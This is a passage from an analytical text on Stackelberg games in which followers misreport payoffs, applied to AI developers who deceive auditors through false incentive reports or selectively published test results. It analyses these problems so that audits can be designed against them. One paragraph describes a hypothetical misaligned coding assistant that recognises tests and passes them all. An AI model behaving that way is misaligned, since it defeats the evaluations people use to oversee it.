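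In other trees the follower loses far more by insisting on a unique result. Chen and colleagues give two examples in which the best inducible distribution pays the follower 1.5. In one, the follower can secure payoffs below 1.5 but arbitrarily close to it. In the other, it can secure at most α, which can be any number no greater than −1. Some games have no strongly inducible distribution. For example, if only the leader moves and it values all the outcomes equally, nothing the follower reports can make it prefer one of them.

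A follower can determine in polynomial time which of these situations it is in. With pure commitments, it tests each final outcome and picks its favourite among those that pass. When the leader can randomise, the payoffs that the follower can secure form a finite collection of single values and open intervals, which are ranges without their endpoints. In the stopping game, the mixes of B and C contribute the interval between 4 and 4.5. If the follower cannot secure the upper limit of the collection, it can still compute a report that secures a payoff within any chosen ε of that limit.

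The pessimistic follower, like the optimistic one, always does at least as well when the leader can randomise as when the leader cannot, if we count payoffs that the follower can approach but not reach.

### When the follower gives up almost nothing

Chen and colleagues also work out exactly when the pessimistic follower can match the optimistic one, or get arbitrarily close. With pure commitments, this requires one of the follower's best inducible outcomes to be strongly inducible. When the leader can randomise, the follower has more ways to break a tie.

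The follower can do so if one of its best inducible distributions mixes two outcomes worth different amounts to the leader. It moves a little probability toward the outcome the leader prefers, which barely lowers its own payoff and makes the leader strictly better off than with the alternative. This is how the follower gets close to 4.5 in the stopping game.

If none of its best distributions has this form, one of them must either be strongly inducible already or contain an outcome z that the follower can improve for the leader. For the second option, the path to z must pass through a branching point where the follower moves and which meets two conditions:

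- z gives the leader at least the lowest maximin value among the branches that the follower does not take there.
- Somewhere below that point, the leader can mix z with another outcome that it likes better.

For example, suppose we replace B and C in the stopping game with a single outcome D, worth 1 to the leader and 5 to the follower. D is now the follower's best inducible outcome, but the leader also gets 1 from stopping. If the leader can randomise, the follower can report that stopping is worth 4.97 to it. The leader then plays A with probability 0.01 and D otherwise, which gives the leader 1.03 and the follower 4.97. If the leader can make only pure commitments, it cannot add a small chance of A, so the follower can secure only 2, from A, which is what it would get by being honest.

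In the tree with X, Y and Z, the follower has no move on the path to Z, so it cannot threaten to leave that path if the leader changes its plan. The follower therefore cannot break the tie, and the gap between 5 and 1 remains.

### A unique equilibrium is not evidence of honesty

The leader's calculation does not use the follower's true payoffs, so one cannot tell from the number of equilibria whether a report is true. In the game where the follower wants row 3, an honest report and the false report with the entry 1/24 both have a unique SSE, which gives the leader 1 under the honest report and 0.52 under the false one. In the game with two entries of ¼, it is the honest report that leaves several equilibria.

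A follower that wants a unique equilibrium may have to give the leader slightly more than its maximin value, but it can often make the extra amount as small as it likes. In return, its false report works more dependably. Similarly, if a developer's report leaves an auditor with only one reasonable decision, the developer can be more confident about what the auditor will do, but the auditor has no more reason to believe the report.

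## Theory: when an indifferent follower can be counted on

Even when a report leaves only one strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the follower is often indifferent between two actions at the leader's commitment. In the earlier two-by-two game with α = 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) and its journal version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), give the standard defence of the assumption. The leader can remove the tie with almost no loss of payoff, so the defence does not rely on the follower's goodwill. In that game, the leader can do this by playing row 1 with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8.

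### Why a small change usually works

Suppose column j is one of several best responses to a commitment x, and some other commitment z makes j the only best response. Let the leader follow x with probability 1 − t and z with probability t. Column j is at least as good for the follower as any other column at x and strictly better at z, so it is the only best response to the mixture, however small t is. The leader loses at most t times the difference between its highest and lowest payoffs. In the example, z is row 2, and t = 1/80 lowers the probability of row 1 from 0.8 to 0.79.

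Von Stengel and Zamir call a follower's action inducible if, with the follower's payoffs fixed, some commitment by the leader makes it the only best response. The term has a different meaning in the work on false reports, where it describes outcomes and distributions that the follower can bring about by choosing which payoffs to report.

An outcome can be inducible even if its response is not. In the two-by-two game, the false report α = 1 can induce the outcome at row 2 and column 1. But under that report column 1 at best ties with column 2, so it is not an inducible response. If the leader also earned 1 from row 2 and column 1, the same report would make this outcome the only SSE, but the leader still could not induce the response.

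A third column shows how the defence can fail:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 0, follower 0.2 | leader 1, follower 0.2 |
| Row 2 | leader 0, follower 1 | leader 0, follower 0.2 | leader 0, follower 0.2 |

In the SSE, the leader plays row 1 for certain, the follower picks column 3, and the leader gets 1. But columns 2 and 3 always give the follower the same payoff, so no commitment gives it a reason to choose column 3 over column 2. The best the leader can secure is a payoff just below 0.8, when the follower chooses column 1.

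The leader's optimistic value is its payoff in an SSE. Its pessimistic value is the payoff it can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, if the follower breaks every tie against it:

optimistic value = the maximum over x of the maximum over j in BR(x) of L(x, j)

pessimistic value = the supremum over x of the minimum over j in BR(x) of L(x, j)

The supremum is the lowest number that the payoffs never exceed, whether or not any commitment reaches it. In the three-column game, the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0.8.

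Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the two values are equal in generic games, meaning all games except a set that has probability zero when the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. For example, if the third column gave the follower slightly more than 0.2, the leader could guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing row 1. If it gave slightly less, the follower would never choose it and both values would be 0.8. In any game, adding a constant to the follower's payoffs in one column shifts that column's advantage over the others by the same amount. At most one value of the constant lets the column tie for best without ever being the only best response, and a random draw will almost surely miss that value.

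They also show that, in a generic two-player game, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game (an outcome where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy). This no longer holds with three or more players.

### Patrols that cannot skip a target

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) studies defenders that must protect targets in fixed groups. In one example, the defender can send patrol A, which covers targets 1, 2 and 3, or patrol B, which covers target 4.

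| Target | Patrol | Attacker's payoff if uncovered / covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered / covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | A | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | B | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

In the SSE, the defender sends each patrol half the time. The attacker then expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from the fourth. By assumption it attacks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But if patrol A goes out slightly less often, the attacker strictly prefers target 3, and if it goes out slightly more often, the attacker strictly prefers target 1. Either way the defender gets about 0.

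The defender can do better by sending patrol A with a probability slightly above 9/14. Target 4 is then the attacker's only best choice, and the defender gets about 8.8. Guo and colleagues define a commitment's utility guarantee as the best worst-case payoff that the leader can approach with commitments arbitrarily close to it. Their inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment with the highest guarantee, together with the response it secures. One always exists, and in their tests it took about as long to compute as an SSE.

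The fixed patrols matter because they prevent the defender from reducing the protection of target 2 alone. If patrol A could occasionally skip target 2, the attacker would strictly prefer to attack it. Guo and colleagues prove that when patrols can skip any of their targets, every SSE in which the attacked target has some protection is also an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. Air marshals assigned to a series of connecting flights don't meet this condition, because they can't skip individual flights.

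This example still depends on a coincidence, because three targets give the attacker equal payoffs at the same patrol probability. If target 2 were worth 0.01 more to the attacker whether covered or not, the defender could secure about 50, so the result is consistent with the theorem on generic games. But with an even split the attacker would prefer target 2 by only 0.01, and a slight error about the attacker's payoffs could undo the defender's plan.

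Guo and colleagues also generated 50 random games in each of ten settings with 400 to 800 targets. The SSE payoff was higher than the SSE commitment could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting. Another commitment had a higher guarantee in only 4% to 14% of the games, so the SSE commitment was often still the best available even when it could not guarantee the SSE payoff. The payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences much more likely than continuous draws would. Analysts who rate targets on a short scale would create the same kind of coincidence.

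### Pure or unstable commitments

The defence shows that the leader can get close to its SSE payoff, but not that the SSE commitment itself is safe. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an SSE unstable if, at the leader's commitment, the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader then has a single optimal commitment, and if that commitment is mixed, it is unstable.

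The proof divides the leader's commitments into regions by which column is the follower's best response. Within a region, the leader's payoff is a weighted sum of the row probabilities, so its maximum lies at a corner of the region. A corner that is not a pure strategy must lie on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two columns. Random leader payoffs almost surely differ between those columns, so one is worse for the leader.

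In the simplest case, the leader and follower each have two actions, and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader and 0 otherwise. The leader's optimal commitment is either one of its pure actions or an even mix of the two. The even mix makes the follower indifferent, and the leader is safe from the follower's choice only if the leader's payoffs have exactly the same sum in both columns, one for each follower action.

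In the original two-by-two game, a probability of 0.8 is optimal but unstable, while 0.79 and 0.799 are both safe against a follower that always picks its best response. But the closer the leader gets to 0.8, the less the follower loses by choosing the other column. At 0.79, choosing that column reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01 and the leader's by 0.79. The theorem of von Stengel and Zamir holds, but the small change it makes to the leader's probability leaves the leader exposed to small mistakes by the follower.

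Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the possible loss is small. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and puts at most D at risk is no more than D/W times a constant that depends on the number of actions. Large losses may still be unlikely, because the optimal commitment may be pure.

If the follower's payoffs are random too, each row almost surely has only one best response, so an optimal pure commitment is stable. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) shows that in such games, if an optimal commitment is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game with the follower's best response. Otherwise, another row would give the leader more against the same response, and the leader could do better by mixing in a little of that row without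 changing what the follower does. An optimal pure commitment therefore gives the leader no more than its best simultaneous equilibrium. When committing does give the leader more, its optimal commitment is almost surely mixed and unstable.

A pure commitment can be unstable when the follower cares only about reaching a threshold, because many of its payoffs are then equal. The following game has the form of a counterexample by Bulinski and colleagues, with numbers filled in:

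| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader 0, follower 1 | leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 1, follower 1 | leader 2, follower 2 |

With these payoffs, the leader mixes the rows evenly, the follower picks column 2, and the leader gets 3. If the follower instead only wants a payoff of at least 1, column 1 always satisfies it, but column 2 does so only in row 2, so the follower picks column 1 if there is any chance of row 1. In the SSE, the leader always plays row 2 and gets 2 from column 2. But column 1 satisfies the follower equally well and gives the leader only 1, and no small change in the leader's strategy can break the tie in favor of column 2. The example disproves an earlier conjecture that the leader's SSE payoff never falls when the follower cares only about reaching a threshold. The conjecture holds whenever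 the original game has a pure optimal commitment.

### Players who dislike risk

So far the players have cared only about average payoffs. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* adds uncertainty about the state of the world and lets each player dislike that uncertainty. A leader may then want the follower to randomise but have no way to make it do so.

In one example, two states are equally likely and neither player knows which is true. The follower chooses between actions a and b. The leader gets 1 if the follower picks a in the first state or b in the second, and 0 otherwise. Both players value an uncertain payoff at its average minus its average shortfall below that average. If the follower always picks a, the leader gets 1 in one state and 0 in the other, which it values at ½ − ¼ = ¼. If the follower picks each action with probability ½, the leader expects ½ in both states and,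 with no shortfall, values this at ½.

The follower prefers a when the leader plays its first action more than half the time and b when it plays it less than half the time. At exactly half, the follower is indifferent among a, b and every mix of them. In the optimistic equilibrium it mixes evenly and the leader gets ½. But every other commitment, however close, makes the follower choose a or b for certain, so the leader can secure only ¼. Unlike the failure in the patrol game, this one does not depend on a coincidence, because slightly different payoffs would move the point of indifference but the follower would still switch directly between a and b there.

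The paper proves that the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values disappears under two conditions. First, the follower must strictly prefer a blend of two equally good uncertain payoffs to either one alone, unless the two are the same in every state. Second, different mixes of its tied actions must give it different payoffs in at least one state. The gap disappears because the follower then has a single best response to every commitment, and this response changes gradually with the commitment.

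### Planning for a follower that makes small mistakes

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below its best. The leader picks the commitment that gives it the best worst-case payoff across those actions. The model covers both a follower that miscalculates and a leader that misjudges the follower's payoffs, and the leader doesn't need to know which has happened.

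The table below returns to the three-column game and shows what the leader gets from four commitments. In the last column, δ is 0.1.

| Probability of row 1 | Follower breaks ties for the leader | Follower breaks ties against the leader | Worst response within 0.1 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The optimistic value is 1, the pessimistic value is 0.8 and the robust value is 0.7. The maximin value, where the follower may do anything, is 0. At 0.7, the follower gets 0.3 from column 1 and 0.2 from the others, so switching would lower its payoff by the full 0.1.

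Gan and colleagues prove that the robust value lies between the maximin value and the SSE value, and never rises as δ grows. They also prove a bound on how much the leader loses by being cautious. Let Δ be the largest number such that, for every follower action, some commitment makes that action better for the follower than every other action by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, the robust value is at least the SSE value minus δ/Δ.

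The bound does not apply to the three-column game, where Δ is 0 because columns 2 and 3 always tie. Without column 3, Δ is 0.2 and the SSE value is 0.8, so the bound guarantees at least 0.3, though the true robust value is still 0.7. The proof uses the same kind of mixture as the defence of tie-breaking, but with a larger step. When the leader plays row 2, column 1 is better for the follower by 0.8, so the leader needs to shift one-eighth of its probability from the SSE commitment to row 2 to create a margin of 0.1, which lowers the probability of row 1 from 0.8 to 0.7.

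Robust commitments are harder to compute than SSEs. Gan and colleagues show that even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every game. Their exact method works when the follower has only a few actions. Simpler commitments are not always good substitutes. In one of their games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the SSE and maximin commitments each do at least ¼ worse than the robust one against a follower that may choose any nearly best action.

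This kind of caution does not protect the leader from a false report, and it can increase the follower's gain from misreporting. In the original two-by-two game, suppose the true α is 0.2 but the follower reports 0.8. A leader that trusts the tie-breaking rule plays row 1 with probability 0.2, so it gets 0.2 and the follower gets 0.8. A leader that allows for mistakes of up to 0.1 plays row 1 with probability 0.1, so it gets 0.1 and the follower gets 0.9. The caution is also unnecessary here, because the follower is indifferent only under its reported payoffs. Under its true payoffs, it strictly prefers column 1 even when the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.2.

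## Applying the theory to a developer and an auditor

We can apply the theorems on false reports to AI safety reports by treating the auditor as the leader, because it commits to a rule for inspection or approval, and the developer as the follower, because it reports its incentives and later responds to that rule. The best outcome the developer can achieve by lying is then the inducible distribution that gives it the highest true payoff.

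This application is an interpretation, not a result of the work on false reports. Birmpas and colleagues prove their theorems for games in general. Chen and colleagues' practical example is an online platform that learns what each customer will pay, while customers change their credit cards to mislead it.

The auditor is a good choice for the leader because an inspector can announce how often it will inspect, while a company with a duty to follow the rules can hardly announce that it plans to break them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) makes this point about inspectors who must spread a few visits over a long period, for example to prevent the theft of nuclear material.

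Recent models of AI audits assign the roles in the same way. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor announces how intensively it will check whether a company has removed certain data from a trained model, and the company then decides how thoroughly to remove it. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), the auditor sees only statistics with noise added to protect the people whose data the audit uses. The auditor commits to how it will divide its follow-up work and the available precision among several kinds of harm, and the developer then decides where to put its safety effort.

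In one of their examples, three harms start out equally large, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention evenly, the developer puts 0.177 units of effort into each. If the auditor moves 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of its privacy budget to the first harm, the developer's effort there rises to 0.375 and its effort on each of the others falls to 0.049. The developer in these models chooses an action and does not report its payoffs, so the models support the choice of roles but do not test the theorems about lying.

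### An inspection game

A small game with invented payoffs shows what the theorems would mean for an auditor. The auditor either trusts the developer's account of a model or inspects the model directly. The developer is either careful or careless about finding and fixing the model's faults.

| | Developer is careful | Developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor trusts | auditor 3, developer 2 | auditor 0, developer 3 |
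| Auditor inspects | auditor 2, developer 1 | auditor 1, developer 0 |

The auditor would most like to trust a careful developer, because trusting saves the cost of an inspection, but the developer would most like to be careless and not be inspected.

Let p be the probability that the auditor inspects. The developer's expected payoff is 2 − p if it is careful and 3 − 3p if it is careless, so being careful is a best response when p is at least ½. The auditor gets 3 − p when the developer is careful, so it inspects only as often as needed to keep the developer careful. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the auditor inspects half the time and the developer is careful. The auditor gets 2.5 and the developer gets 1.5. The auditor's maximin value is 1, which it can guarantee by always inspecting.

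von Stengel solves games of this shape in general. If carelessness gains the developer T when the auditor trusts and costs it K when the auditor inspects, the auditor should inspect with probability

p = T / (T + K)

Here T and K are both 1. If the auditor could not commit, both players would randomise. The auditor would still inspect half the time, but the developer would be careless half the time and the auditor's payoff would be only 1.5. Commitment therefore raises the auditor's payoff by 1 without lowering the developer's.

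At p = ½ the developer is indifferent between being careful and careless, so this SSE is unstable in the sense of Bulinski and colleagues. If the developer were careless, the auditor would get only 0.5. The auditor can fix this with little loss by inspecting with probability 0.51. The developer then strictly prefers to be careful, and the auditor still gets 2.49.

It is harder for the auditor to keep its promise. Once it expects the developer to be careful, it would rather trust than inspect. Von Stengel suggests deciding whether to inspect with a roulette wheel or some other device whose probabilities the developer can verify. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audits to models of people who game an automated classifier. It explains that without a commitment everyone can see, people respond to the audit risk they believe they face, which may be lower than the real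 one.

In the same work's test for deterrence, the probability of an audit times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. In the inspection game, a careless developer gains 1 if it isn't inspected and loses 1 if it is, so the penalty is 2 and the auditor must inspect half the time. With a penalty of 4, the auditor could inspect a quarter of the time and get a payoff of 2.75.

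An auditor may also run out of inspections. Suppose it can inspect only one of two releases. The developer will be careless at most once, and it gains 1 if it isn't caught and loses 1 if it is. The auditor should inspect the first release with probability ⅓, according to von Stengel's formula for repeated inspections. The developer is then careful with the first release. If the auditor inspected that release, the developer is careless with the second, so a careless release gets through a third of the time.

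### A false report that helps both players

Now suppose the auditor does not know the developer's payoffs. The developer says it always does better by being careful, perhaps because a careless release would drive customers away. It reports a payoff of 1 for being careful and 0 for being careless, whatever the auditor does.

An auditor that believes this will trust, because trusting gives it 3 and inspecting gives it 2, and this is the only SSE. If the developer is then careful, as it reported, its true payoff is 2. Both players get 0.5 more than they would after an honest report, because the auditor saves the cost of inspecting.

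No other lie would earn the developer more. The developer can get at most 2 by being careful. An outcome in which it is careless is inducible only if the auditor gets at least 1, which means the auditor always inspects and the developer gets 0.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives another example of a lie that helps both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation, and the leader then commits to cooperate. Each player gets −1 instead of −2. This works only if the leader has to choose a single action, because a leader that could randomise would cooperate just half the time and the follower would gain nothing from the lie.

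The theorem guarantees the auditor at least its maximin value of 1 only if the developer does what its report implies. Once the auditor trusts the developer, being careless raises the developer's payoff from 2 to 3 and leaves the auditor with 0.

The developer's payoff of 2 is the best a follower can get by lying. Calling this outcome "leader-optimal" would be wrong, but the terms are easy to confuse. Chen, Deng and colleagues, in *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, call a lying follower the "conceptual leader" of a larger game because it commits to a report and the other player responds.

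"Leader-optimal" describes the outcome for a developer that commits to its own conduct before the auditor decides. In the inspection game, such a developer would promise to be careful exactly half the time. The auditor would then get a payoff of 1.5 whether it trusted or inspected, and if it broke the tie in the developer's favour by trusting, the developer would get 2.5. A developer is unlikely to make that promise in public, but it might commit to a policy about which test results to publish, as models of persuasion assume.

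### If inspecting costs the auditor nothing

Some auditors have no reason to economise on inspections, for instance because the developer pays for them. We can represent this by giving the auditor a payoff of 3 when the developer is careful, whether or not the auditor inspects, and leaving the other payoffs unchanged.

If the developer reports that taking care is always its best choice, the game now has many strong Stackelberg equilibria (SSEs), because the auditor expects 3 from trusting, from inspecting and from any mixture of the two. The developer gets 2 if the auditor trusts but only 1 if the auditor always inspects, and the report gives the auditor no reason to prefer trusting. Birmpas and colleagues exclude ties of this kind from their theorem on unique equilibria.

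The developer can restore uniqueness with a stranger report:

| | Developer is careful | Developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor trusts | auditor 3, reported 0 | auditor 0, reported 0 |
| Auditor inspects | auditor 3, reported 0 | auditor 1, reported 1 |

According to this report, the developer does better by being careless whenever there is any chance of inspection. If the auditor always trusts, the developer is indifferent and chooses care under the usual tie-breaking rule. The auditor therefore expects a payoff of 3 from always trusting and at most 1 from any other commitment, so always trusting is its only optimal commitment.

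The careful outcome now depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the original game, the auditor could inspect slightly more often to give the developer a strict reason to be careful. Under the reported payoffs, inspecting more often would make carelessness strictly better, and the auditor cannot inspect less often because it already never inspects. If it expected the developer to break the tie in favor of carelessness, it would always inspect and get 1. Any other report that left a careful outcome as the only SSE would have the same weakness. The auditor gets 3 from every commitment to which care is a best response, so the SSE can be unique only if there is one such commitment, and the developer must be indifferent there.

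With this false report, the auditor also gains no protection from requiring the developer to act consistently with its reported payoffs. If the auditor trusts and the developer is careless, the developer is still choosing a best response under those payoffs, so its behaviour does not expose the lie. The developer gets 3 and the auditor gets 0. In practice, an auditor would probably become suspicious earlier, when told that inspections make carelessness worthwhile.

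The result changes if the auditor gets even slightly less from inspecting a careful developer than from trusting one. If inspecting gives it 2.99, the simple report that care is always better for the developer makes trust the only SSE again. But the auditor then prefers trust by only 0.01, so a slight error in its estimates could lead it to inspect.

### Test results and payoffs

The biggest difference between the theory and a system card is that the follower in the theorems reports its own payoffs, whereas a developer writing a system card mainly reports test results. The auditor learns from these results how dangerous the model is.

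How dangerous the model is affects the auditor's own payoffs, which the theorems assume the auditor knows. Suppose the auditor believes the table above and thinks that always inspecting guarantees it a payoff of 1. If the model is more dangerous than the published results suggest, a careless release might give the auditor −5 when it trusts and −2 when it inspects. Its true maximin value is then −2. A misleading selection of test results can hide this value from the auditor, whereas a false payoff report can neither hide it nor lower it.

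Test results are sometimes relevant to the developer's incentives. For example, if a model has few faults, the developer saves little by neglecting to fix them. But the auditor would have to work out this connection itself, and no theorem about payoff reports covers it.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models something closer to what developers publish. It simulates AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator, and each company publishes the highest benchmark score it has measured so far. Every score is a real measurement with some random error. If a model's ability stayed the same, the highest of forty measurements would on average exceed it by about 2.2 standard errors. The regulator cannot observe the models' abilities directly and has to act on public information, such as scores and incidents.

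### Which lies are possible

In Birmpas and colleagues' model, the follower can report any payoffs. A developer that selects from real results has fewer options. If it ran a test five times, it can publish any of 31 different selections of the scores, or none of them, but it would have to make up any other score.

The model of Gan and colleagues is closer to this situation. The follower has one of finitely many types, each with its own payoffs, and can only report being one of these types. The leader knows how likely each type is. The results also extend to leaders whose payoffs depend on the follower's type, which would cover an auditor that does not know how dangerous a model is.

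A follower's lies can hurt the leader even when the follower has few to choose from. In the paper's main example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is one of two types, depending on the prices of wildlife products. If a type A poacher is honest, the ranger patrols the first area three-quarters of the time, and the poacher gets 0 while the ranger gets ½. If the type A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger patrols each area half the time, and the poacher gets 1 while the ranger gets 0. If the poacher could pretend to have any payoffs at all, its best lie would earn it about 1.005, only slightly more than it gets by imitating type B.

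Even the finite model gives a developer too much freedom, because it lets every type imitate every other type. A developer that selects which results to report can show only results it has. If its lowest danger score is 50, it cannot pass for a developer with a score of 20 by leaving results out. Models of disclosure build on this limit.

Birmpas and colleagues leave open how well a follower can do when its reported payoffs must stay close to its true ones, as they might if an auditor could rule out large lies. In the inspection game, the developer gains even from small lies. Suppose it overstates each of its two payoffs for care by s and understates each of its payoffs for carelessness by s. The auditor then inspects with probability ½ − s. With s = 0.1, the auditor inspects 40% of the time, and a careful developer gets 1.6 instead of 1.5. When s reaches 0.5, the auditor stops inspecting.

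Any exaggeration, however small, leads the auditor to inspect too rarely to deter the developer. At a 40% inspection rate, the developer's true payoff is 1.8 from carelessness and 1.6 from care. If the developer is therefore careless, the auditor gets 0.4, compared with 2.5 after an honest report. An auditor that knows the developer's payoffs only roughly therefore needs to inspect more often than the formula gives.

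### Whether the developer acts as it reported

In the theory, a follower that lies about its incentives has to keep acting as if the lie were true, but a developer that describes its incentives in words and then works where the auditor can't see does not.

Repeated dealings could give the developer some reason to stay careful. Suppose the auditor trusts the developer until it discovers a careless release, then inspects half the time from then on. The developer gains 1 from a careless release but, once discovered, loses 0.5 in every later round. If the auditor notices every careless release, the developer will stay careful as long as it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. If the auditor notices only one in ten, the developer must value each round at least about 95% as much as the one before. Few companies racing to release new models are likely to be that patient.

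A developer may also change its behaviour gradually. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) models one regulator and one firm over several reporting cycles. The firm decides when and how far to drift from the rules, so compliance in early cycles is weak evidence of compliance in later ones.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a safety argument can depend on an assumption of this kind, although the strategic player in its games is the AI system itself. In its example, a company thinks a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, and the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could tell tests from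 real use, it would pass all 1,000 tests anyway, and the probability would stay at 50%.

The same calculation works only if the developer counts every test. If the developer leaves out the failures, an assistant that fails 1% of the time will appear to have a perfect record.

### Whether the auditor believes the report

The auditor in the theorems takes every report at face value. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rational leader might fail to notice the deception for a time, especially if it deals with a huge number of followers at once, but they do not claim that it would be deceived forever. This reasonably describes an online shop, but an AI regulator deals with a small number of leading developers, knows who they are and has good reason to ask what they would gain by lying.

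Suppose a more sceptical auditor thinks the developer could be one of two kinds. The first kind always does better by being careful. The second has the payoffs in the original table and will be careless if the auditor trusts it. Both kinds want the auditor's trust, so both will report that they always do better by being careful, and the auditor learns nothing from the report.

If the auditor assigns probability r to care really benefiting the developer, trusting gives the auditor 3r on average. Inspecting half the time gives it 2.5 with either kind of developer, as long as an indifferent developer is careful. Trusting is therefore better only if r is above five-sixths, and the auditor must get this confidence from somewhere other than the report. The less the auditor loses by inspecting a careful developer, the more confidence it needs to trust. If inspecting a careful developer gives the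 auditor 2.9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to about 98%.

An auditor that expects lies can also plan for them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the leader commits to a probability of auditing each possible report, knowing that the agents will respond to those probabilities. Gan and colleagues let the leader announce in advance how it will treat each report, which can remove some of the incentive to lie.

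### What the developer knows about the auditor

To find its best lie, the developer has to know what the auditor wants. It could try to learn this with the method of Chen and colleagues, which uses many false reports to force the leader, here the auditor, to reveal its preferences. For example, if the developer claims that it will be careful whatever happens, the auditor's choice shows whether it would rather trust or inspect a careful developer.

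Their newer work on learning a leader's incentives shows that a follower can in this way construct payoffs that rank almost all outcomes as the leader does and make exactly the same outcomes inducible. The follower cannot recover the leader's exact payoffs, because different payoffs can lead to the same commitments. Chen and colleagues conclude that a leader still cannot rely on secrecy about its aims to prevent manipulation.

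A developer releases only a few models a year, so it could not easily use this method on an auditor. Ties are also a problem, because the earlier version of the method requires the follower to be able to ask about a particular equilibrium. That work leaves open what happens when the follower can only observe which equilibrium the leader picks. If inspections cost the auditor nothing, a developer that saw the auditor trust it once would not learn that the auditor was equally willing to inspect.

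But a developer may not need experiments. Regulators publish their rules and often the reasons for them, and an auditor has to announce how it will inspect if it wants its commitment to deter anyone. So it is safer to assume that a large developer knows roughly what its auditor cares about.

The same method could also help the auditor. Chen and colleagues mention that regulators might want to examine the motives of companies that commit first. A regulator could, for instance, open accounts with different user profiles on a platform and see how the platform treats each account.

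### When an auditor could rely on the report

In the inspection game, the auditor can safely trust the developer if care is the developer's best response to trust. This requires the developer to expect to lose at least 1 from carelessness even when the auditor does not inspect. If half of all careless releases later came to light through accidents or whistleblowers, a penalty slightly above 2 would be enough. The developer's claim that care is its best response would then be true whenever the auditor trusted it, and the auditor could check the claim from the penalties and the rate of discovery.

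The auditor also needs information that the developer cannot shape about the AI model's dangers. Burnat and Davidson assume that a regulator or a trusted service controls how the audit statistics are released, and that the developer can neither replace this process nor add noise to the results. They state that their method does not cover a developer that controls the release of the statistics and cannot be checked. A developer that writes its own system card is in that position, except where outside evaluators run the tests and publish the results themselves.

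If these conditions do not hold, the auditor can still use what it knows about the developer from other sources. Suppose it does not know the developer's exact payoffs, but is sure that a careless developer would gain at most 2 when trusted and lose at least 1 when inspected. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should inspect with a probability just above two-thirds, which gives it a payoff of about 2.33 from a careful developer. This payoff is less than the 2.5 it could get if it knew the developer's payoffs exactly, but it does not depend on anything the developer reports about its incentives.

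## Theory: choosing which test results to show

A developer that publishes only real test results can still choose which tests to run and which results to show. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, usually with a "sender" (here, the developer) who has or can gather information and a "receiver" (here, the auditor) who acts on what the sender shows. The conclusions depend heavily on whether the developer has to choose before or after it sees the results.

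### Choosing a test in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a sender designs a test and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. The receiver knows which test the sender chose, sees the result and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In the paper's example, a prosecutor plans an investigation to persuade a judge. The same numbers can describe a developer seeking approval for a model.

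Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is safe, and at first neither side knows whether it is. The auditor gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so it approves if the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer wants approval in either case. Without a test, the auditor always refuses. With a test that never makes mistakes, it approves 30% of the time. The developer's best test passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones:

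| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 30% | 0% |
| Model is unsafe | 30% | 40% |

A model that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the auditor is indifferent between approving and rejecting it, and approves. The auditor therefore approves 60% of models, although it knows that 70% are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to win approval.

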